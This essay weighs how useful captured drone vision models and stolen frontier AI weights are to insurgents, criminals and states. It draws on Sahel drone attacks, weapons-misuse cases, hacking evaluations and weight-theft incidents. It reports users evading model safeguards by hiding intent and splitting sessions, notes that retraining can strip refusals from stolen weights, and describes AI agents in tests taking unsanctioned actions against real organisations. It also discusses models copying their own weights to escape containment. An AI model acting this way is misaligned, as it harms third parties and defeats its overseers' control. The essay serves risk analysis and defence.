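There is less public evidence on robots. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre examined a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. They partly broke the encryption protecting its configuration files and found that the robot regularly sent data to outside servers without notifying its owner. They focused on spying and hacking, and did not report copying or reusing the robot's models. Someone who controls a robot through its network connection can do harm immediately, without studying its weights.

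### Easy reading and crude countermeasures

*BarraCUDA* describes an attack that took days to recover a small part of one model from a Jetson board. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia, working with a computer from the same family, reportedly simply opened the files. Some machines in the field have no protection, while the Hornet may have had enough to keep Russia out. Captors will start with the unprotected machines.

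Researchers use a detector's weights to calculate their camouflage, but the countermeasures seen in the field are white paint and old tyres. There are no published measurements of how well either works. Armies may lack the models they would need for anything better, or they may have found that paint is good enough for now.

Crude countermeasures are also the ones that outsiders notice. Photos of a zebra-striped truck appear on social media within days, but a truck painted to resemble grass and trees, like the cars in the US Army-funded study, would look like any other camouflaged truck in a photograph.

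## Non-state groups: how they obtain autonomous weapons software

An insurgent group may lack the engineers and models that the Ukrainian and Russian armies already have. It could gain more from reusing a captured model than those armies would, but only if it can't get similar software more easily elsewhere.

### What armed groups fly now

Drone attacks by armed groups have spread quickly in and around the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (Lyammouri and Milnes, 2026) counts 245 incidents in seven countries between September 2023 and early July 2026. The groups have borrowed heavily from drone tactics used in the war in Ukraine, and Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) shows that they were still doing so in November.

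One of the most elaborate attacks came on 11 March 2026, when the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a mostly Tuareg separatist coalition, sent about 25 drones at a military camp in Gao, in northern Mali. The attack took 18 pilots. Although news reports called it a swarm, Lyammouri and Milnes note that it doesn't meet NATO's definition, which requires drones that fly autonomously and communicate with one another. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the FLA's growing precision to skilled operators and better reconnaissance.

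A limited search of public reporting found no confirmed case of an insurgent or terrorist group using a drone that recognises its own targets, and no case of such a group reusing a model from a captured machine. Specialists have mostly written about terrorist use of AI-guided drones as a future development. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon*, published in March 2025, treats combining AI with drones as a future opportunity for extremists, and JISS (2025), an Israeli think tank, calls AI-enabled targeting a growing risk.

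This is weak evidence that it has never happened. Ukrainian investigators had to open the V2U to learn how it worked, and insurgents' drones probably get less scrutiny. Groups have also had few chances to capture a suitable model. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Few of those can have come down near Mali.

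Without a captured model, armed groups in the region went from dropping improvised bombs to attacking a defended base with 25 drones in two and a half years.

The FLA did briefly hold one advanced piece of drone equipment. In April 2026, the FLA and the al-Qaeda-linked group JNIM attacked Kidal together and captured an intact ground control station for the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish-made drone. Lyammouri and Milnes don't report that either group used it.

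### Free software and ready-made modules

Even the V2U, one of Russia's most autonomous drones, reportedly uses a trained version of the YOLOv5 object detector, according to CSIS. Anyone can download YOLOv5 for free, so someone who recovered the model from a V2U would get a public network plus whatever Russia's retraining had added.

That retraining may not be very hard to replace. CSIS's report on Ukraine, which draws on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, found that Ukrainian companies deliberately train small models on small datasets. They collect some of the pictures from social media and build on open-source vision software. They also make modules that fit many kinds of drone. Each is a compact chip with the software already loaded, sometimes with a camera attached. A group that managed to buy one would get tested software without recovering anything from a wreck.

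Volunteers have started a drone programme that now uses onboard vision on a large scale, though they had government support. Civilian engineers and volunteers designed Russia's Molniya in garages, and the first reports of its use in combat date from May 2024. The state then paid for mass production. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with roughly 400 of the far more expensive Lancets.

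The homing software that CSIS describes on the Molniya is very simple. A person picks the target, and if the radio link fails, the software keeps the drone pointed at whatever stands out from the background. It doesn't classify targets, so it couldn't tell a tank from a tractor. The Molniya therefore became a useful weapon with no trained detector on board, captured or otherwise. (The one that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had targeting code that went further.)

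An insurgent group can download a detector in an afternoon, but it would find the rest of the Russian volunteer effort harder to copy because it can't openly run drone schools. Project Archangel, a volunteer network founded by a Russian entrepreneur in 2022, has training centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine. It has taught thousands of people, usually in courses of two to three months, and in August 2025 it became a partner of the arms maker Kalashnikov.

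CSIS also finds that Russia builds many of its military and government applications on open-weight models, including Llama and Mistral from the West and Qwen and DeepSeek from China. These are general-purpose language models, not drone detectors, so they cannot replace a model recovered from a wrecked drone. But a non-state group can download the same files as the Russian government, and no company can later cut off the group's access.

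### Help from a state

*The ungoverned sky* (Paterson and Khalil, 2026) reports that Lebanon's Hezbollah was the first insurgent group known to have a drone programme, and that it built the programme with significant Iranian support. A group with a sponsor like Iran can get complete drones, spare parts and instructors.

The FLA's case is less clear. *From Donbass to the Malian desert*, an AFP story on Seneweb, reports that the rebels use methods they learned from Ukrainian services. In July 2024 a Ukrainian military intelligence official implied that Kyiv had given them information for an attack. But SpaceWar quotes Ulf Laessing, who runs a German political foundation's Sahel programme, as saying that Ukraine made such claims to impress its Western partners.

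Other groups seem to have managed mostly by themselves. In ADF's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026), the terrorism researcher Don Rassler calls African extremists' drone innovations "mostly homegrown" and says the extremists can learn what they need about Ukraine from YouTube and Instagram.

The help in these accounts consists of equipment, training and information. A state that wants to arm a group can supply its own drones and software, which it understands and can repair. It has little reason to supply an enemy's model instead, unless it wants to be able to deny that it helped.

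### A stolen vision kit

Hackers can steal a drone's software without recovering a crashed drone. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a Russian espionage group that stole a complete development kit (a set of software tools for building on a product) for a drone vision system. The group spent several days reverse-engineering the system and worked out its architecture, parts and suppliers. It also copied the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers.

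Anthropic doesn't say whether the kit contained weights or whether Russia used anything it learned. But the theft produced some information that a wreck probably could not have, including details of a product the maker hadn't announced, because captured drones show only what the enemy has already fielded.

These hackers were probably working for the Russian state, since Anthropic's evidence fits public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. But non-state groups may come to use the same route. Anthropic also found a hacktivist and several profit-seeking criminals running campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. If Anthropic is right, it may soon be easier for a non-state group to break into a drone company than to find an intact drone whose software it can read.

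### Six weapons cases

The same threat report covers six cases in which people used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, for work on conventional weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it could link to these cases.

| Location | What the users worked on | How far they got | Who they appear to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Guidance software for a rocket and missiles | One rocket test, which apparently failed | A cell in the north of the country |
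| Russia | An autonomous attack-drone swarm | Simulation, and code loaded on to real boards | A small team of freelancers |
| Russia | Buying dual-use goods despite trade controls | Supplier searches, tenders and orders | A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau |
| China | A system for intercepting torpedoes | A specification, parts of the software and a proposal of over 200 pages | Someone linked to a defence manufacturer |
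| China | Targeting software for jamming and suppressing air defences | 12 versions, with a scenario set in Taiwan | A defence researcher |
| China | Intelligence on microwave weapons and their suppliers | Briefings and a 23-page report | A defence intelligence writer with a team of three |

Only the Yemeni cell and the Russian freelancers look like possible non-state groups. Anthropic doesn't say who the cell works for, and it couldn't verify the freelancers' claim to have money from Russian state bodies, including the defence ministry.

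The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once and gave them separate jobs, such as writing code, reviewing it and doing research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests, partly because the users hid their purpose and spread the work over many sessions. Within hours of the rocket test, the cell returned to Claude for help working out what had gone wrong.

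After the ban, they lost a useful assistant but kept the simulation tools they had already built, which run offline without Claude. A group can therefore keep some of what it gained from a general-purpose model after losing access.

The freelancers' case is more relevant to captured models, because they needed a vision model and made their own. They began in mid-May 2026, scraped combat footage from Ukraine from public sources, sorted the equipment in it into friendly and enemy, and trained the model on it. They designed the swarm so that its software could pick targets, including people, and set off the explosives with no human decision. Anthropic describes tests in simulation and on real circuit boards but doesn't report any flights.

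A captured detector might have saved this team some of the sorting and training. It would not have given them the coordination between drones or most of the other software they were trying to build, and they used Claude for those parts. Anthropic doesn't report how accurate the team's own detector was, so it's hard to tell how much better a captured one would have been.

Anthropic says the people in the weapons-development cases already had expertise and access to hardware. The cases are therefore evidence that a general-purpose model helps capable people work faster, but not that it can turn a group with no engineers into a weapons developer.

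Anthropic also sees only its own users, and it chose these cases because they were notable. It mentions no captured model in any of the six, but a group that had copied one from a wreck might not have told Claude. Other AI companies presumably have similar customers. WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026), which summarizes a terrorism journal's July issue, describes terrorists' growing use of AI and gaps in the industry's safeguards.

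### Simulated drone flights

A companion study, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), tested how well general-purpose models write drone software with no human help. Rather than flying the drone themselves, the models wrote the program that flew it in a simulator with wind, sensor noise and a camera.

In the main test, each launch began with the drone already in the air, a few hundred metres from a vehicle that the testers had marked in the first camera image. After each launch, the model received the result, the footage and a flight record, and could revise its program before trying again. It had 12 launches per trial and five trials in each of nine settings, or 540 launches in all. The settings varied how the vehicle moved, how well it stood out and its surroundings. The starting position also changed with each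 launch, so a model could not succeed by memorising one scene.

| Model | Parked, easy-to-see vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 80% | 47% |
| Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% |
| Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% |

Each setting had 60 launches, so Kimi K3's 1.6% is a single hit. When the vehicle was a dull colour that blended into the scene, only Opus 5 hit it, on 8% of launches. All the models scored close to zero when the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it.

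The finished programs were better than these percentages suggest, because the scores include early attempts. A model that missed six times, fixed its program and then hit six times would score 50%, although its final version never missed. A group building a weapon would care mostly about the final version.

The simulation's graphics were much simpler than a real landscape, which made the task easier, but real drones often carry better cameras than the simulated one, which made it harder. Because the models also worked without the internet, ready-made software or a human partner, Anthropic calls the results "a floor rather than a ceiling".

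That seems fair for the software, but a weapon also has to work outside a computer, and Anthropic acknowledges that nothing substitutes for tests on real hardware. The Yemeni cell also had a flight simulation, and its rocket still appears to have failed.

#### Free models against frontier models

The performance gap between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 roughly measures how much stolen frontier weights would have helped a group in September 2026. Anyone can download K3, but a group that wanted Opus 5's performance had to steal the weights or get past Anthropic's safeguards, which now include new filters for weapons work. On this task, a moving vehicle was hit about half the time with Opus 5 and almost never with K3. Even with the stolen weights, a small group would struggle to run the model.

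K3, the free model, did much better at the easier task of dropping a payload on a marked, stationary target. The payload landed within five metres in 83% of its flights, compared with essentially all of Opus 5's. But JNIM's pilots have been dropping bombs by hand since 2023, so software that does this adds little, and K3 was poor at what armed groups couldn't already do.

This may not last long, as Anthropic expects open-weight models to close the gap. The company sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in warning about open ones, but its test results do little to make its own products look safe.

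### When a captured model would help

With most of these routes, the group has to find out for itself whether the software works. An army has usually tested its detector on thousands of pictures and then in combat, and a group that captures the finished detector benefits from that testing. This is the best reason to think that captured models could matter to non-state groups.

Suppose a group has two guidance programs, one that hits 60% of the time and one that hits 80% (these figures are invented). By ordinary statistics, the group would need about 80 test flights with each, or 160 in total, to be fairly sure which is better. For comparison, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the FLA used about 180 training drones to prepare for the whole Gao attack. A group that knew one of the programs had already worked for an army could skip most of this testing.

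In the drone tests, the models' main difficulty in the harder settings was keeping track of the vehicle. Anthropic notes that some drones in service use a dedicated tracking module, which would remove this problem. A captured tracker could therefore handle the task that AI-written software did worst, while a general-purpose model wrote the surrounding software, which doesn't come with the captured weights. Better general-purpose models could thus make captured models more useful to groups without engineers.

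Insurgents also have a long history of reusing what they find. JISS notes that al-Qaeda and the Taliban made bombs from unexploded ordnance in Iraq and Afghanistan. Once one group had a working model, others might soon get it too. Lyammouri and Milnes found that the delay between one group adopting a drone capability and another following has shrunk to as little as two months.

But a captured module is much less useful than a captured model. Unexploded shells are plentiful, but a group that put its only working guidance module on an attack drone would destroy it in the first strike. To use the software again, the group would have to copy it first. According to CSIS's report on Ukraine, opponents can copy drone hardware within weeks, but encryption makes reproducing the software considerably slower. An unencrypted drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would be much more useful to the group because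 its software would be easier to copy.

The army's tests of a captured model may not apply to the group's war, and a group with a different camera and different targets would have to repeat some of them. If the group can buy a tested module, it gets the same benefit without these problems, and probably gets instructions too.

A non-state group would probably want to run a captured model against its own opponents rather than use it to develop countermeasures against its original owner. The captured model would therefore stay useful for just as long even if the owner updated its own copies.

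### Drones, explosives and pilots

Lyammouri and Milnes conclude that a shortage of drones, rather than a lack of capability, probably keeps Sahelian groups from doing more damage. The groups have demonstrated advanced tactics but use none of them on a large scale. JNIM carries out the most attacks and increasingly drops bombs from its drones, which lets it reuse them.

Better software could help a group hit more targets with a small stock of drones. According to CSIS's report, autonomous navigation in Ukraine raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80% and cut the number needed per target from eight or nine to one or two. At those rates, a group with 40 drones could expect to hit 20 to 40 targets instead of four or five.

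Groups in the Sahel are unlikely to gain that much, because the improvement in Ukraine came largely from flying through jamming. Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents, so pilots can usually keep control of their drones until they reach the target. The FLA also has drones that it steers through a fibre-optic cable, which Lawfare describes as less susceptible to jamming. A cable solves much the same problem as onboard AI without needing a model.

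Onboard recognition also costs money that could buy more drones. A small attack drone costs several hundred dollars, and the cheapest Jetson module now costs $349, so adding one might nearly double the price. If the price doubled, the hit rate would also have to double to get the same number of hits per dollar, which is impossible for a group whose pilots already hit more than half the time. Simple homing software needs less computing, though, so it would add less to the price.

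The larger saving may be in training. Using Ukrainian training data adjusted for conditions in the Sahel, Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the Gao attack took about 8,600 hours of training, or nearly 480 hours for each pilot if the pilots received all of it. They also estimate that the training used 180 drones, about seven times as many as the FLA launched on the day, though nobody has counted the real figures. According to CSIS's report on Ukraine, soldiers can learn to operate a drone with autonomous features in half an hour to a day.

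If software removed even half of that practice, the FLA would have had about 90 more drones to attack with. This is a much stronger reason for a group to want autonomy than jamming is, at least in the Sahel. The benefit is the same whether the group captures the software, buys it, downloads it or gets it from a sponsor, so it makes autonomous software more valuable without making capture a better way to get it. The groups are also training good pilots without it. In Lyammouri and Milnes's data, the share of attacks by operators with only basic skills fell from about 71% in 2024 to 43% in 2025.

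Electronic parts are probably not the main obstacle. CSIS looked at 705 AI-related components from Russian drones and found that more than half came from US companies, most of them ordinary commercial products. If a country under heavy sanctions can get them, a group that needs a few dozen probably can too.

Explosives are a bigger problem for some groups than for others. Suitable warheads are widely available in the Sahel, according to Lyammouri and Milnes. Lone attackers and small cells elsewhere can buy drones easily, but Dass (2026) points out in *Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* that commercial drones can't carry much. A captured detector wouldn't increase the weight they can carry.

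The FLA's own footage of the Kidal assault shows only four drone strikes. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute this to too few operators, too little equipment and unreliable drones. Onboard software could have helped with the shortage of operators, but the FLA would still have needed more and better drones.

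## Theft of frontier weights: expert analyses, capability tests and incidents

When Anthropic banned the Yemeni rocket cell, the cell kept its offline simulation tools but lost access to the model that had helped write them. If the cell had been running a stolen copy on its own computers, Anthropic could not have cut it off and would probably never have noticed the rocket work.

### What a thief gets that a customer does not

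A customer's requests pass through the developer's computers, where software and staff can look for misuse. Anthropic could describe its six weapons cases only because it could see what the users were asking. A developer can't see the requests of a thief who runs the stolen model on their own machines.

Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and these aren't copied with the weights. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, which builds a safeguard into the weights themselves. Further training can undo this, often easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The analysis describes open-weight models, but a thief has the same access to stolen weights.

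A thief can also run as many copies as its hardware allows and retrain them for its own purposes, and the developer can't recall any of them. If the thief posts the weights online, the developer permanently loses control over who uses the model.

A vehicle detector captured from a drone has no refusals to remove, and no company monitors its use. The captor mainly learns about an enemy's weapon, while someone who steals frontier weights can do things the developer would otherwise stop.

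### RAND's five security levels

Most of the vocabulary for discussing weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the US research organisation RAND. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including hacking, bribery and physical break-ins, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the kind of attacker a company at each level could probably stop.

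| Level | Attacker the company could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

An unencrypted drone like the one in Zaporizhzhia would fail even SL1, since an amateur who found it could copy the files.

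RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. It included an attack route if there was evidence that attackers had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several vouched for non-public cases. The experts then estimated how feasible each route was for each kind of attacker, and the published scores are rough averages of their answers. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes. The scores are therefore informed guesses, and nobody tested them by trying to steal a company's weights.

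RAND concentrated on weights because they combine everything that goes into a model. Reproducing GPT-4 from scratch would have required the data, the methods and a reported $78 million for training. Someone who steals the weights needs only enough computing power to run the model, plus its architecture, which RAND considers harder to keep secret than the weights. The files can reach terabytes, which gives the owner a better chance of noticing the theft, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that compression weakens this protection.

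AI companies don't publish which security level (SL) they have reached. In *Security*, a 2025 conference talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. If that estimate was right, most could keep out ordinary criminals, but a determined state could probably have got in.

The estimate is informal and 18 months old, and companies have had time to improve their security since. Thiergart also co-leads a task force that wants US laboratories to be able to reach SL5, and a wide gap would support its case. Still, given this estimate, the 5% chance of theft in the break-even case looks low for a state that makes stealing the weights a top priority.

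Thiergart suggests that SL5 could also involve disconnecting systems from outside networks and making them radically simpler, and asks whether a company at SL5 could keep running models for customers. A developer makes money by letting millions of people use its weights indirectly, which makes the weights hard to lock away. An army has a similar problem because it can't use a drone while keeping it locked away.

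### Stealing the methods

A thief would need more than the stolen weights to build a model's successor. They would also need what RAND calls algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2024 report, lists 44 ways these can leak.

One estimate is that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. At that rate, a developer a year behind in methods would have to spend nearly $4 billion to match a training run like Grok 4's, which cost roughly $1.3 billion by the earlier estimate. If the developer obtained all the newer methods, it could match the run for roughly $1.3 billion.

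Companies can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but their methods are also in code, documents, messages and people's heads. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even weak attackers could exploit human weaknesses, such as an employee who says too much at a conference. The main defence is to give each person only part of the information. At the highest security levels, this would require isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel, and would slow research.

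Some AI methods fit into a few lines of code, which complicates the Gillis' argument that know-how is hard to steal. The submarine and fighter programmes they discuss depended on skills that nobody could write down. But a thief still needs a skilled team and a lot of chips to use these methods, so a state with a large AI industry might prefer to steal them, while a state without one would get more from the weights. There is little know-how to steal from a YOLO detector because its methods are public.

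### A test with the safeguards off

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest hacking test so far. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Each model had to take administrative control of the research section. AISI gave the models only the goal and planted no weaknesses for them to find.

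Even so, two OpenAI models succeeded every time they finished a run.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months building the network with a security company and expected it to last much longer. The first model to complete an earlier AISI test, on a small, weakly defended network, did so only in April. AISI estimated that the earlier test would take a human expert about 20 hours.

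The conditions favoured the models in several ways. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that automatic protection was running but no person or AI was watching for intruders. AISI had switched off an important Windows defence because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The network was small and used no cloud services, unlike most real organisations' networks.

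According to Zorz, AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could also improve the models' results. A state that stole the weights could supply all three.

AISI had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary customer could do. This makes the test more relevant to judging the value of stolen weights, because a thief could remove those safeguards too.

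The low cost matters even if real defenders would catch most attempts. If a security team stopped 99 of every 100 attacks (an invented figure), an attacker would spend about $17,000 for one success, at $168 per attack. In practice each failure would alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder, but an attacker could spread its attempts over many organisations.

Irregular, a security company that tests models on real software and hardware, reports a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model building on a break-in that a different model had begun, which saved time and money. It also calls for tests with active defenders, which Zero Energy lacked.

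Access like this could give a state years of another country's secrets, or the next frontier model. Zero Energy's fictional company resembles an AI developer in that its most valuable assets are its research. A thief could also use one stolen model to help steal its successor. A captured vehicle detector can help its captor survive drone attacks, but it can't hack into computer systems.

### AI research and stolen models

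A state could also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* that its agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) had completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Researchers had given them those tasks in October, and the figure for March was 23%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

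This doesn't mean that AI does 46% of OpenAI's research, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and presumably prefer those they expect an agent to manage. OpenAI is also measuring its own product. The agents work with OpenAI's code and computers, which a thief would have to replace.

Even so, a model that completes nearly half of such tasks could help an established research team a great deal. It could not replace the team, because someone still has to choose the tasks and notice the failures. China, which has several leading AI developers, would therefore get more research help from a stolen model than a state with few AI researchers would, although it would also need that help less.

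If a stolen model helped a laboratory find a better training method, the laboratory would still have that method after the model became obsolete. Someone who captures a detector learns, at best, how to make another detector.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they can't reliably stop it. Thiergart argues that developers should treat capable models as possible insider threats, because a model might try to copy its own weights out of the data centre or take over the computers it runs on. Security would then have to contain the model as well as keep thieves out. Thiergart doubts that any containment could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely, but thinks it could delay an escape.

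Models have already gone beyond their instructions during tests. AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Its follow-up examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer. Most got in by basic methods, such as reusing exposed login details.

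These incidents happened to organisations that watch their models closely and have experts to investigate. A thief would probably watch less closely and would have strong reasons to hide an accident. The thief might also have retrained the model to stop refusing requests, which could weaken other limits the developer trained into it. So theft could raise the risk of losing control of the model even if the thief meant no harm.

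The incidents are still far from an AI system that nobody can stop, and the case for that outcome rests mostly on argument. But it is at least possible with a general model that can write code and break into networks. A vehicle detector can cause deaths by mistaking a tractor for a tank, but it can't make plans or copy itself to another computer.

### What has leaked so far

As of early December 2026, no theft of a current frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The known cases are leaks of older models or losses of something else.

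| Case | What outsiders obtained | Weights of a leading model? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's language model, 2023 | Weights, posted online | Yes, for its time |
| Mistral's model, 2024 | Weights, posted online | Arguably |
| Former Google engineer, indicted in 2024 | Trade secrets | No |
| Chinese distillation campaigns, since 2024 | Models' answers | No |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Some customers' data and partial or unfinished weights | No sign of it |

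By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked permanently, and arguably a second, and cited reports on Meta and Mistral. Anyone who had downloaded a copy could keep it. But both companies gave away many of their weights anyway, so the leaks are weak evidence of how well a company like OpenAI protects a model it wants to keep private.

The absence of a confirmed theft since then is weak evidence about the chance of one. If the chance were 5% a year, three years would pass without a theft 86% of the time. If it were 20% a year, that would still happen 51% of the time. Both figures assume that any theft would become public, which may be wrong. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, whereas an army usually knows how many drones it has lost.

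#### Insiders

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Thiergart appears to refer to the same case when describing an engineer who took more than 500 documents on chip design. The stolen material was methods and designs, not weights, which fits the later RAND report's warning about people. An employee who can take 500 documents from a company with a strong reputation for security might also be able to help someone reach the weights, but the case doesn't show that.

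#### Distillation

The largest known campaigns collected answers from models that anyone could query. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of industrial-scale distillation. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the companies had collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this.

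Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface as early as 2024. In February 2026, according to Fox News, Anthropic alleged that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fake accounts, and Google reported campaigns of more than 100,000 prompts. These claims come from US companies and officials, who have commercial and political reasons to stress Chinese copying.

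Distillation, which officials often describe as theft, gives the copier much less than the weights would. The copier collects the model's answers through accounts the developer can close, then has to pay to train its own model on those answers. The resulting model imitates some of the original's abilities, usually less well.

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3 come from three of the accused companies. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind closed models on hacking tasks, and AISI and its US counterpart found that Kimi K3 also trailed the leading US models. Any copying by these companies had not closed the gap, and what remains of it roughly indicates how much they would gain from having the frontier weights.

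#### The Fireworks break-ins

In October 2026, criminals reached some model weights at Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two break-ins. In the first, the intruders took account information and secrets such as access keys. In the second, later that month, they got in through another company that hosted Fireworks' development machines.

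The company said in its updated notice that the intruders had reached keys, pieces of training data and some model weights belonging to a few customers. Chinese-language reports differ on whether the weights were incomplete (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*) or unfinished (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). The difference matters because a model with missing layers won't run, but a partly trained one will, though less well.

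There is no sign that these were frontier weights or that the criminals wanted them. 杨 reports that the attackers steal access to AI services and resell it, leaving the victim to pay. But the case shows that weights can leak through a supplier's supplier. Frontier developers also rely on outside data centres, though they have much more reason to guard their models than a customer with a small specialised one.

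### Running a stolen model

The table estimates the cost of renting data-centre chips to run a stolen model, using hypothetical model sizes. The estimates assume Nvidia H100 chips, which each have 80 gigabytes of memory and usually come in servers of eight, with at least a tenth of the memory kept free for computation. The rent is $2.25 per chip-hour, the midpoint of the range Denain and Wu used for training costs.

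| Model size | Storage per weight | Memory for the weights | Chips | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion weights | 1 byte | 1 TB | 16 | $26,000 |
| 1 trillion weights | 2 bytes | 2 TB | 32 | $53,000 |
| 5 trillion weights | 1 byte | 5 TB | 72 | $118,000 |
| 5 trillion weights | 2 bytes | 10 TB | 144 | $237,000 |

This is enough to run one copy, which can handle many requests at once. Newer chips have more memory, so a thief would need fewer of them. The thief would also need engineers, and perhaps false names to rent the chips.

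Most armed groups couldn't meet these costs. A group like the FLA, which struggles to get enough drones, isn't going to buy 72 data-centre chips. But a rich criminal gang could afford them, and the sum is trivial for almost any state.

What the thief can do then depends on how much more hardware it has, and hacking needs relatively little. At AISI's median cost, $1 million would pay for about 6,000 runs like those on Zero Energy. A thief would pay its own running costs instead of OpenAI's prices, and might run the model less efficiently, but the total would still be small for a spy agency.

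Running a stolen model for research would take far more chips. OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Giving 500 researchers that much each would cost a state $1.2 million a day, or about $440 million a year. At $2.25 per chip per hour, the same money would rent about 22,000 chips around the clock. The true number would probably be lower because list prices include OpenAI's other costs and any profit, but a country under strict chip controls would still have trouble getting enough chips.

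Selling the stolen model's services would be harder still. In a short online post about why attackers might steal weights, Banerjee argues that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and economies of scale. This is good reason to doubt that a thief could take over a developer's business or replace much of its own country's office work with stolen AI. These constraints do little to limit espionage, for which a few thousand runs could be enough.

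The hardware objection therefore reduces the monthly gain *g* much more for some uses than for others.

### How long the lead lasts

Stealing frontier weights gives a thief less of an advantage as open-weight models improve. On 3 December 2026, Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher and author, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Epoch AI's October figure for the gap in cybersecurity, which the break-even case used, was six to seven months.

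The estimates differ mainly because Raschka used scores from a broad set of benchmarks, while Epoch looked only at cybersecurity. AISI's results suggest that the gap may also grow with task length. In its tests, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking problems but nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. A thief who wanted to break into networks would care most about the long tasks, so six months seems a better guess than three for that use.

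A lead of a few months can matter a lot when models improve quickly. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a model with a three-month lead could complete tasks about 1.6 times as long, and one with a seven-month lead could complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. Later models improved faster than the trend.

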